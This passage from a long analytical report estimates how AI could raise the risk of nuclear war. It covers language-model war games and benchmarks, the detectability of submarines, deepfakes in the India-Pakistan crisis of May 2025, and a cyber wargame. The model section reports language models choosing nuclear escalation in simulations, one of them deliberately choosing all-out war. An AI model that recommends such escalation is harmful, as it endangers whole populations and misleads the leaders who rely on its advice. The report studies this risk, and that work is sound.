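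This is evidence that automation has some coercive value, although the effects are modest and not entirely consistent. It is weaker evidence that states will adopt automation, because the experiment measured how targets react to a threat, not what the state making the threat would do. As Guest noted, a government could also bluff instead of automating. Schwartz and Horowitz answer that spies might expose a bluff and that a government caught lying would be less likely to be believed the next time it made a threat. They still expect most leaders to refuse to automate, but they worry about states that fear losing their leaders in a first strike or are losing a conventional war.

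### Language models in simulated crises

No operating record exists for an AI that recommends nuclear launches, so its errors can't be counted. The closest substitute is a set of experiments that put large language models, the software behind chatbots, into simulated crises. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations and found that most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a US-China war game without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

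Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options, described in words, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The player that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

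Payne reports that tactical nuclear use, meaning battlefield strikes with smaller weapons, occurred in 95% of games. That figure may be somewhat high because he appears to count every action at or above tactical use on his scale, which ranks a threat of strategic strikes higher. A player who went straight from conventional war to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons without firing any.

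All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Players reached it three times, and only Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, which became all-out war under a rule that Payne built in to represent accidents. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe.

Deadlines mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

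In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues published a benchmark with a simpler design and a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The escalation questions offered five options, which were not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival. Eight models answered every version five times with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses across all 151 scenarios.

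| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Lead a state through a game of many turns | Recommend one action in one scenario |
| Nuclear use | 95% of games; 64% to 86% of each model's games | Under 2% of answers for every model |
| Nuclear threats | 100% of games had nuclear signalling | 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model |
| Effect of context | Much more escalation by GPT-5.2 under deadlines | Nuclear threat or use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States |

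GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap. It crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a 2% chance on each turn would give about a 28% chance per game (1 − 0.98^16). Reaching 64% would require a chance of about 6% per turn. The remaining threefold difference presumably comes from the rules and the stories, especially the reward for out-escalating an opponent.

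The benchmark answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of cases a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Taking the majority answer from several runs can reduce random errors of this kind. If a model wrongly recommended a strike in 10% of independent runs (an invented figure), a majority of five runs would do so less than 1% of the time. Repeated runs do not correct an error that the model makes consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often, though only 1.9% of the time.

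### Why a rate in a game is not a probability in the world

It is tempting to put these rates straight into the chain. Hellman's figures imply about 0.02 serious crises a year (0.06 × 0.33), and West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time. Combining these with the two studies gives:

- with Payne's rate: 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15% a year
- with the benchmark's rate: 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.08 ≈ 0.003% a year

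The first answer is five times Guest's total allowance for delegated launch, and the second is about a tenth of it. The nearly fifty-fold difference comes from how the experiments were designed, so neither number can be used as an estimate.

Even if the two rates agreed, a bigger problem would remain. As with automation bias, AI adds only the difference that the software makes, so the model's rate has to be compared with a human rate. Human advisers may have made some of the same recommendations to threaten nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues point out that some nuclear states openly threaten early use, but they collected no human answers to the same scenarios. Payne had no human players either. Lamparth and colleagues did have human experts, but did not include nuclear options.

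The options models are given also affect their choices. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of escalation prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 12 of 64 cases, usually proposing a mix of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In Payne's games, the models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, and every gain came at the opponent's expense. Real leaders can look for settlements that benefit both sides, and they have to live with the consequences of a nuclear war.

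Comparisons within a study are more useful than the absolute rates. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. A deadline or an alarming phrase can change a model's advice, which matters to anyone testing software for a military headquarters. The results apply only to the versions tested, and a configured military system might behave differently.

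### Would anyone stop the error?

If a machine can fire by itself, the third factor is close to 1 unless the designers leave a person able to intervene. If the machine only gives advice, the factor depends on how much leaders trust that advice. None of these works measures that trust among people with authority over nuclear weapons, and the cadets' 8% comes from identifying aircraft.

Saltini's project ran two tabletop exercises with experts from the five powers. Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis. Leaders seemed more likely to accept advice that matched what they already believed, and younger participants tended to trust AI more. These observations come from a workshop and include no rates.

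If people follow advice selectively, multiplying the average rate of wrong recommendations by the average rate of acceptance gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of crises are mild and half severe. In mild ones, the software wrongly recommends a strike 1% of the time and the leader accepts that advice 2% of the time. In severe ones, the figures are 9% and 30%. The averages are 5% and 16%, which multiply to 0.8%, but the correct figure is (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.30) / 2, or about 1.4%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, since a frightened leader would be more open to a recommendation to strike, and the models were sometimes more likely to recommend one when the prompt described a threat to survival.

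Estimates for this pathway should therefore focus mostly on AI that advises leaders. A machine with launch authority would be extremely dangerous, but history, the pledges and the political obstacles all make one unlikely, and even Dead Hand kept a person in the bunker. The pledges don't rule out software that drafts options for a leader, and militaries already want it. Guest's 30% share may be reasonable if it mainly covers such software, but nobody has measured whether the software makes a leader's decisions worse, or by how much. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

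### Conventional weapons at machine speed

AI could also push a conventional war towards nuclear use without being part of nuclear command. Guest worries that autonomous weapons might react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene. Automated trading offers a partial precedent, since it contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when hundreds of billions of dollars of market value vanished within minutes. A small clash could similarly become a serious defeat before either government had decided to escalate. The commentator in AI Frontiers adds that states hide their military AI from one another, so rival systems will probably first interact directly in a real conflict, where nobody can predict the result.

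The evidence so far is mixed. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, and both sides used AI to find and attack targets. One military analysis described the hunt for hidden launchers as a "90-second war" that went on for months. The war did not lead to nuclear use, but Iran had no known nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about a clash between two nuclear powers. Drones may make clashes less dangerous, because shooting one down kills nobody aboard. The Metaculus forecasters gave this as a reason for keeping their estimate of the probability of a deadly air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces before 2028 down to 19%.

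Even a very fast conventional defeat leads to nuclear war only if someone then decides to use nuclear weapons, and none of these works estimates the probability of that decision. Guest's figure for autonomous weapons, 1.5% relative to the baseline, is a guess at the combined effect of all the steps. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the two routes might reinforce each other, because a government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours has more reason to automate its nuclear forces before its leaders are killed.

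Speed also reduces the time for checking an alarm. The commentator in AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors with the help of AI-enabled guidance, could cut the usual 15 to 30 minutes for a nuclear decision to fewer than ten. The fault tree's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If staff need an average of 3.5 minutes to explain a false alarm and can spend the whole window on it, 1.4% of false alarms are still unexplained after 15 minutes (exp(−15/3.5)), compared with 24% after five (exp(−5/3.5)). Not all of that increase is due to AI, because a missile that glides low and turns in flight would shorten the warning somewhat even with older guidance. Only the minutes lost beyond that count towards AI's share.

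## How much would weaker second-strike forces add?

Faster weapons leave leaders less time to check an alarm, and better sensors could make them afraid to use the time they have. That fear is central to the pathway to which Guest gives the largest share, 45%. The chain has three steps. AI makes submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. A government then comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that an attacker could destroy its nuclear forces, or that it could destroy a rival's. In a crisis, somebody strikes first, or a state that has moved to launch on warning fires on a false alarm. Leaving the change of posture aside for now, the calculation is:

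added rate per year = P(a government believes that forces are vulnerable) × (serious crises per year) × (extra chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war because of that belief)

Detection raises only the first factor in this product, but nearly all the published figures are about whether an attacker could find or destroy the weapons.

### Calculations of vulnerability

The best-known calculations come from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. According to the Belfer Center's summary of their work, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would have left an average of 182 intact in 1985 and 20 in 2017. With two warheads per silo and independent failures, the 2017 average falls to two, but there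 is still an 87% chance that at least one silo survives (1 − 0.99^200).

In 2006, Lieber and Press also modelled an American first strike on Russia, using the same models Cold War analysts had used to show that neither superpower could disarm the other. Their results suggested that an American strike could destroy even Russia's large arsenal (Lieber and Press 2016, *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*).

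Neither result measures the effect of AI. The accuracy came from better missile guidance and better ways for submarines to determine their own position, so it belongs in the baseline. AI would matter more for finding weapons that move, where the evidence is thinner. The Belfer Center summary describes better radar satellites, drones and data processing, but gives no probability that a search would find a hidden submarine or launcher. Lieber and Press estimated sensor coverage of North Korea's road network, but Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points to a footnote where they concede that those results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. Because of secrecy, they also relied on Cold War data about Soviet submarines, which leaves their case about modern ones partly speculative. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber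 and Press offer no technically valid basis for applying their claim to American missile submarines.

Analysts disagree about silos too. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes simulations of a Russian attack on America's 400 silos with one, two, three or more warheads aimed at each. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions, about 100 to 200 missiles survive. An average of 100 silos would survive three independent warheads each if each warhead had a 37% chance of destroying its target. If that chance were 90%, an average of 0.4 silos would survive. The attackers are different countries, which may explain part of the gap, but the assumed effectiveness of the warheads plainly determines the result.

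### The probability of transparent oceans

For submarines, one study does give a probability. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) asked whether the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors would cover the water finely enough to detect large foreign objects such as submarines. The nine researchers, most of them at the Australian National University, met for a workshop in May 2019 and listed ten developments that would affect the answer, including underwater communication, batteries, new kinds of sensor and ways of hiding submarines. They started each at a 50% chance of going far enough to matter. They then judged how strongly each would influence the others, almost always at 75% or 90%, and added 29 observations from 16 papers and reports. A program used by intelligence analysts combined these judgments.

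| Assumptions | Probability that the oceans become transparent |
|---|---|
| All ten developments included | 80% |
| The searching state has no geographical advantage | 71% |
| No progress in hiding submarines | 88% |
| Neither | 83% |

These answers mostly reflect the inputs, which made a high result almost unavoidable. Of the 26 observations about detection, the team rated 23 as making success "very likely", which the program treats as 90%. A single think-tank report from 2015 supplied seven of the 26. Only one of the ten developments covers ways of hiding submarines, and including it lowers the answer from 88% to 80%. Bradbury and colleagues conclude from this small reduction that avoiding detection "may be insuperable", although their model left little room for a larger one. They preferred words such as "likely" to figures because figures could suggest more precision than their judgments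 had. The study's foreword mentions a contrary view from the naval scholar Norman Friedman, who had concluded the year before that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

The 80% is also a total, and AI's share can't be separated out because there is no version of the calculation without AI. The workshop's early list had a heading for AI, but the final model folded it into computer science and information technology. And detecting a submarine is easier than destroying a whole fleet at once.

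### Ten submarines and one breakthrough

Suppose an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines. (The figures in this example are invented.) The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With only four submarines, it is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | All of four | All of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, independent | 6% | 0.1% |
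| 90%, independent | 66% | 35% |
| 99%, independent | 96% | 90% |
| 90%, all depending on one method | 90% | 90% |

If the outcomes of attacks on each weapon are independent, a large submarine fleet gives good protection against an attacker who is likely, but not nearly certain, to destroy each submarine. To be 99% sure of destroying ten submarines, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each. Better detection therefore barely changes the chance of destroying the whole fleet until detection is nearly perfect, when the chance rises quickly. Spreading weapons across different systems also helps. Adding 100 mobile launchers, each with the same 90% chance of destruction, would cut the attacker's chance of destroying everything to about 1 in 100,000.

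But independence is a poor assumption for AI. If the attacker's 90% chance of destroying each submarine comes from a single breakthrough, such as software that detects submarine wakes in satellite images, the method will work or fail against the whole fleet. The last row of the table shows the extreme case. In a milder case, the method has an 85% chance of working. The attacker's chance of destroying each submarine is 99% if the method works and 39% if it fails. The average chance per submarine is still 90%, but the chance of destroying all ten is 77%, more than twice the figure under independence.

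A shared method also makes failure worse for the attacker. An average of one submarine survives in both the independent case and the extreme one, but an attacker who fails usually faces one or two surviving submarines in the independent case and all ten in the extreme case. A single countermeasure that defeated the method would also save the whole fleet, and the attacker might not know about it until the strike had begun.

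Estimating this step therefore requires the chance that an attack on each weapon would succeed and the extent to which those chances depend on the same discovery. Few figures exist for the first, and the works discussed here contain none for the second.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent claims concern AI that both sorts sensor data and speeds up weapons research. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, argues that disarming strikes are nearly impossible today because an attacker does not know where every launcher and submarine is and lacks missiles precise and fast enough to destroy silos in time. It suggests that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s. Lieber and Press share this concern about the future but consider today's silos more vulnerable.

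Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment make the case against in an interview published in March 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. They describe three threats to a second-strike force. An attacker could destroy every weapon, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

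Winter-Levy notes that a search for submarines would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies depend mainly on sound, and submarines are becoming quieter while growing commercial traffic makes the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but filling even part of the ocean with sensors would take an enormous number of underwater drones. Most of these drones have little endurance, and some would have to operate in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

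The other side would respond, perhaps by jamming signals, feeding false data to the sensors or broadcasting recordings of a submarine to create decoys. Russia and China generally keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensor networks could help protect them. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who works through these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Mobile launchers have simpler defences, such as hiding under netting or bridges or in tunnels. Lieber and Press accept much of this, writing that many countries could greatly improve the survival of their forces given enough time and motivation.

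The disagreement therefore depends largely on speed. Countermeasures take years to design and install. If detection improved gradually, each state would have time to respond, and the calculation would return to 35% or lower. If one state made a sudden leap, its rival might have no countermeasure for a time. Winter-Levy does not rule this out, though he notes that the attacker would have to know it had found every submarine, mobile launcher and silo-based missile. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's objections are weakest in the scenario that most worries AI Frontiers, where AI does the research.

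SIPRI takes a position between these, expecting the main second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, while the smaller and less varied forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Estimates for this pathway should therefore vary by rivalry, because a single number for all nine nuclear-armed states would hide where the danger is growing.

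### Belief on both sides

If a first strike has a 35% chance of destroying all of the victim's submarines, there is a 65% chance that at least one survives, and according to Winter-Levy a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Few leaders would accept that risk. But a victim who believes it has a 35% chance of losing all its submarines has good reason to be frightened, even if the attacker is unwilling to strike.

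*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' argument that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker has to reckon with a small chance of nuclear retaliation. Lalwani asks whether a president would unquestioningly believe an adviser who said an AI system knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Automation bias would have to be extreme for a leader to stake the country's survival on that claim.

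The victim's side is less reassuring. The retired American general John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that an adversary's ability to find submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. Confidence could also fall without any such ability, because governments keep their detection methods secret and rivals have to guess. The following illustration separates the two:

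P(belief) = P(transparent) × P(belief | transparent) + P(not transparent) × P(belief | not transparent)

Suppose leaders would believe their submarines were vulnerable 90% of the time if they were, and 30% of the time if they were not. If the chance of transparent oceans were 80%, the chance that leaders believed their submarines were vulnerable would be 78%. If the chance of transparent oceans were only 20%, the chance that leaders believed this would still be 42%. Reducing the probability of the technical breakthrough by three quarters would therefore reduce the probability that leaders fear it by less than half.

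### From belief to war

Instead of striking first, a frightened government can build more weapons, hide them better, or adopt launch on warning. SIPRI thinks China is probably building up its nuclear forces partly because it worries about advanced American conventional forces, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. More warheads make a disarming strike harder, so the build-up may reduce the vulnerability that prompted it. Russia's revised 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against its bomber bases and early-warning radar. Those attacks threatened only a small part of the Russian arsenal, so they are weak evidence about what a state would do if it expected to lose all its nuclear weapons.

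In Guest's Cold War example, the United States at times tracked every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center summary, and this did not lead to a nuclear strike. Winter-Levy dates the good tracking to the 1960s through the 1980s and attributes it partly to noisy Soviet submarines and partly to geography, since the submarines had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the UK. But finding the submarines did not make a first strike practical. Lieber and Press write that by the mid-1960s each superpower had too many weapons of too many kinds for the other to destroy, and the missiles of the time were not accurate enough. The example is therefore evidence about whether tracking submarines leads to war, but not about whether losing the whole second-strike force does.

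Ludvik's evidence bears more directly on that question. Several times, a great power has considered destroying the arsenal of a much weaker nuclear state and might have been able to do it. None of these crises ended in a disarming strike. Ludvik credits mainly the weaker side's conventional forces, along with alliances, norms and geography. This record is encouraging, but a handful of cases cannot rule out a substantial risk. For example, if there had been five such crises (a made-up number for illustration), the rule that Barrett and colleagues used for events that have never happened would give an average chance of 14% that the next one ends in a strike.

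The weaker state might also act first. Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, reports the argument that small nuclear states have reason to "go early and go massively" before they lose the ability to do so. Lieber and Press argue more broadly that a leader who expects prison or death after losing a conventional war may find it safer to escalate than to wait. They also think that effective weapons against nuclear forces could instead persuade such a leader to accept exile. If they are right, this pathway could lower the risk in some crises and raise it in others. The median expert in the 2024 survey expected more detectable submarines to leave the risk unchanged.

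### What the 45% requires

On the assumed 10% baseline, Guest's share comes to 1.35 percentage points over 30 years, or about 0.045% a year. Hellman's figures imply about 0.02 serious crises a year between the United States and Russia. The remaining two factors then have to multiply to 2.25%:

0.02 × 2.25% = 0.045%

If leaders feared losing their second-strike forces half the time, that fear would need to add 4.5 percentage points to the chance that a serious crisis ends in nuclear war. If they feared this a tenth of the time, it would need to add 22.5 points. Other rivalries would bring more crises, which would lower the required increase. With five times as many crises, for instance, 0.9 points would be enough if leaders were fearful half the time.

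Raising the first factor from 71% to 88%, the lowest and highest results of the ocean study, increases the product by about a quarter, while raising the last factor from 0.1 to 10 percentage points increases it a hundredfold. Published work on detection does not narrow the range for the last factor. Better forecasts of submarine detection would therefore improve the estimate only slightly unless somebody also studied how governments react to news that submarines can be detected.

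A change of posture could add as much risk as a deliberate strike. China and India typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI, which gives them longer to find out that an alarm is false. Suppose there were a 45% chance that fear of a disarming strike would lead one such state to adopt launch on warning, and that the new posture carried a 0.1% annual chance of war through a false alarm. (Both figures are invented, and the second is about a ninth of the fault tree's median for the United States and Russia.) Multiplying them again gives 0.045% a year, the whole of Guest's allowance, without anyone planning a first strike. An analyst would have to count that risk either here or under early-warning errors, to avoid counting it twice. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and Winter-Levy, summarises their view that AI could encourage riskier postures and arms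 races even if it never undermines deterrence.

### Deterrence after artificial general intelligence

Guest's share applies only to futures without transformative AI. For futures with it, the closest thing to a published probability is the forecast on a Metaculus question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). The question opened on 22 July 2024, and in late October 2025 the forecast stood at 30%, based on 34 forecasters. The forecast is conditional on both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and human survival, because the question belongs to a series about life five years after AGI that assumes humans are not extinct, according to *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*.

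The question is whether deterrence still holds, not whether there has been a war. Forecasters on the same platform at that time put the chance of a World War III within five years of AGI at 8%. Even if every such war happened in a world where deterrence had failed, it would occur in only 8 / 30, or about 27%, of those worlds. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions, and a third world war need not be nuclear. Still, the forecasters seem to expect that the end of deterrence would usually not lead to a world war.

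A March 2025 article in Lawfare describes how AGI could break deterrence by letting one nuclear power disable another's arsenal and then threaten a strike without fear of reprisal. The threat alone might be enough to get what it wanted. The danger of nuclear war may be greatest just before the arsenal is disabled, while the weaker side can still use its weapons but expects to lose them soon.

To include the 30% in an estimate, an analyst would have to multiply it by the chance that AGI arrives early enough and by the extra chance of nuclear war once deterrence fails. If the chance of AGI were 50% and the extra chance of war were 5 percentage points (both invented figures), the result would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.75 percentage points. Raising the extra chance of war to 20 points would increase the result to 3 points, as much as Guest's total for all his pathways on the assumed baseline.

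## How much would false information in a crisis add?

Fear of losing an arsenal can grow out of real changes in technology. Someone can also create fear on purpose by inventing a threat. Deliberate deception is what separates this pathway from honest sensor errors, and it can work in three ways:

- A fake deceives leaders directly, for instance through a cloned voice or a fabricated video of a rival's general.
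- Synthetic media stirs up the public, and leaders then find it harder to compromise.
- Intruders break into warning or communication systems, or leaders merely suspect a break-in and stop trusting systems that work.

A third party that wants two other states to fight could use any of these. The calculation is the same in each case:

added rate per year = nuclear crises per year × extra chance that a crisis goes nuclear because of AI-made falsehoods

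Guest's 20% share for degraded information comes to 0.6 percentage points over 30 years on the assumed 10% baseline, or about 0.02% a year.

### The rate of crises

The standard dataset, *Version 16* from the International Crisis Behavior Project, lists 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year. That rate is far too high for crises between nuclear-armed states, because most of the 512 were not of that kind. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) applies the project's definition to pairs of nuclear-armed states, which requires a disruptive act that destabilises their relationship and makes fighting more likely.

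India and Pakistan supply the most frequent recent examples. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, count at least three nuclear crises between them, in 1999, 2019 and 2025. Adding the 2008 Mumbai attacks makes four in 27 years, or 0.15 a year, several times Hellman's 0.02 a year for serious crises between the United States and Russia. Guest's 0.02% a year then needs surprisingly little from each crisis:

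- at 0.15 crises a year: 0.02% / 0.15 ≈ 0.13 percentage points, or one crisis in 750
- at 0.02 crises a year: 0.02% / 0.02 = 1 percentage point, or one crisis in 100

Counting all crises alike is misleading, however. Bell and Macdonald sort them by whether either side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. They rate the risk of nuclear use lowest where first use brings little gain and leaders have firm control, as in the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam. They rate it highest where first use brings more gain and leaders have less control, as in a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea. They attach no probabilities to these ratings. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019) debates how to classify particular cases.

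False information mainly threatens the two sides' control of a crisis, which depends partly on clear red lines and reliable communication between them. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-made falsehoods add 0.01 percentage points to the risk in four crises out of five and 1 point in the fifth. The average is 0.21 points, and 96% of it comes from the fifth crisis. Bell and Macdonald expect the safest type of crisis to be relatively common in the datasets, so a long list of past crises could contain little evidence about the few dangerous ones.

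### Exposure in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how much false material can circulate in a crisis between nuclear powers. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, and the two countries fought for nearly 100 hours. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, collected 1,200 posts from several platforms. Of the 437 they examined on X, only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, the platform's label for misleading posts, and 179 came from verified accounts.

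AI produced some of the most widely seen items. A fabricated image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins drew 9.6 million views. One synthetic video showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat. Another showed the army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and reached prime-time television debates before anyone debunked it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. The founder of a Pakistani digital rights group said the lip movements were nearly perfect, in a report carried by RNZ (2025).

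But recycled footage was the most common kind of falsehood on both sides. Khan and colleagues found old clips from Gaza and Ukraine and scenes from video games, one of which drew 2.2 million views. Indian channels falsely reported a coup in Pakistan and the capture of Islamabad. An Indian cabinet minister shared a claim that the navy had attacked Karachi, illustrated with a photograph of a 2023 drill. The public would still have seen many false reports without AI, so an estimate of AI's contribution should cover only the additional effect of the synthetic items, which nobody has measured.

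Nazir and Imtiaz's report that synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online during the crisis is best treated as unconfirmed. It would be the closest thing to a nuclear deepfake in a real crisis, but the claim appears to rest on Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025), an opinion piece that describes a cloned voice giving instructions to prepare for nuclear war as an example of what could happen. Khan and colleagues did document a false story about a radiation leak in Pakistan, but its makers relied on old hospital photographs and a forged government letter, and it spread on 12 May, after the fighting.

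The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pak N-clash* reports a warning from SIPRI that AI-enabled disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict and possibly led to a nuclear confrontation. The newspaper contrasts this with a statement by India's army chief that Pakistan's director of military operations had raised no nuclear threat. The army chief has reasons to play down the danger, and his remark covers only what one officer said to another. Still, neither side used nuclear weapons despite heavy exposure to fakes. This is weak reassurance, because even if fakes had added a full percentage point to the risk, nearly eight times what Guest's share requires, they would have changed the outcome in only about 1 in 100 such crises.

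### Deceiving leaders

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (2026), Herb Lin, an analyst of cyber and nuclear policy, argues that language models let more people produce convincing falsehoods because it now takes little expertise. In an extract republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), he also claims that synthetic content shapes crisis briefings, often with more impact than traditional intelligence. The three scenarios the Bulletin describes him using to illustrate the danger are all hypothetical.

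A real case from 2008 supports part of his argument. On 28 November, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert for 24 hours, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL, and scrambled fighters. Mukherjee said the call was a hoax. Pakistan's information minister insisted it had come from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008).

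So a false message can reach the head of a nuclear-armed state and change the readiness of his forces within hours, with no AI involved. The caller also tried to reach the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, but American officials ran checks and did not put him through. Pakistan appealed to western capitals to restrain India, and Rice telephoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. The Indian foreign ministry may have inadvertently added to the confusion, but the people concerned could speak directly, and the alert went no further.

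In earlier false alarms, Petrov in 1983 and Russia's leaders in 1995 also looked for other evidence before acting on alarming information. These cases suggest that false reports influence alerts more easily than launches. They do not support the claim that fabricated content usually outweighs intelligence, but they do not rule out that it could for a leader who has no one to call or very little time. SIPRI notes that the short distance between India and Pakistan leaves less time to decide whether to respond to an apparent attack.

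The chance of nuclear use by this route is itself a chain:

P(fake reaches a leader) × P(leader still believes it when deciding) × P(nuclear use, given that belief)

If each step had a 10% chance, the product would be 0.1 percentage points per crisis. But human impostors can also reach leaders, as in 2008. If they would succeed 4% of the time without AI, AI adds only 6 points to the first step, and the product falls to 0.06 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.06 points. That is a little under half of what Guest's share requires at 0.15 crises a year. All of these inputs are invented, and governments can most easily reduce the second. Making more fakes does not increase the risk in proportion, because a single procedure, such as calling the supposed speaker back, can stop them all.

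### Stirring up the public

A fake that every intelligence service recognises can still anger voters. Another person quoted in the report RNZ carried said that fabricated stories in May 2025 fed a nationalist mood "baying for war and more blood". Khan and colleagues conclude that online falsehoods contributed to real escalation, but they counted posts and views, which cannot show that any official chose differently because of those falsehoods.

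Governments have sometimes managed this pressure by staying quiet. In the Stimson Center's panel discussion *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022), one speaker said that Pakistan had withheld information to avoid public demands for action against India. Silence works less well when synthetic footage of the event a government wants to play down has already spread widely.

The pressure need not always favour escalation. Many of the synthetic clips of May 2025 showed the enemy losing or humiliated. An audience that believes it has won may let its leaders stop, or it may see a ceasefire as a betrayal. *Testing the firebreak*, a pair of survey experiments run simultaneously in India and Pakistan, found substantial willingness in both publics to introduce nuclear weapons into a conflict. But vivid information about the effects of nuclear weapons reduced the desire for retaliation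 among people who strongly favoured their own side. Realistic images of a nuclear attack, even fabricated ones, might therefore restrain some viewers.

None of this measures the pressure that leaders feel. A full estimate would need both how much fakes change public support for escalation and how much that shift changes leaders' decisions. The experiments measure attitudes, and the effect on leaders' decisions is harder to observe.

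### Intrusion into command systems

The best experimental evidence concerns attacks on nuclear command networks. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In one scenario, a rival state had incited an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more severe scenario, the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly told each team that it could disable the rival's nuclear command system by cyberattack (an exploit), that the rival could disable the team's (a vulnerability), both, or neither.

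| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0 |
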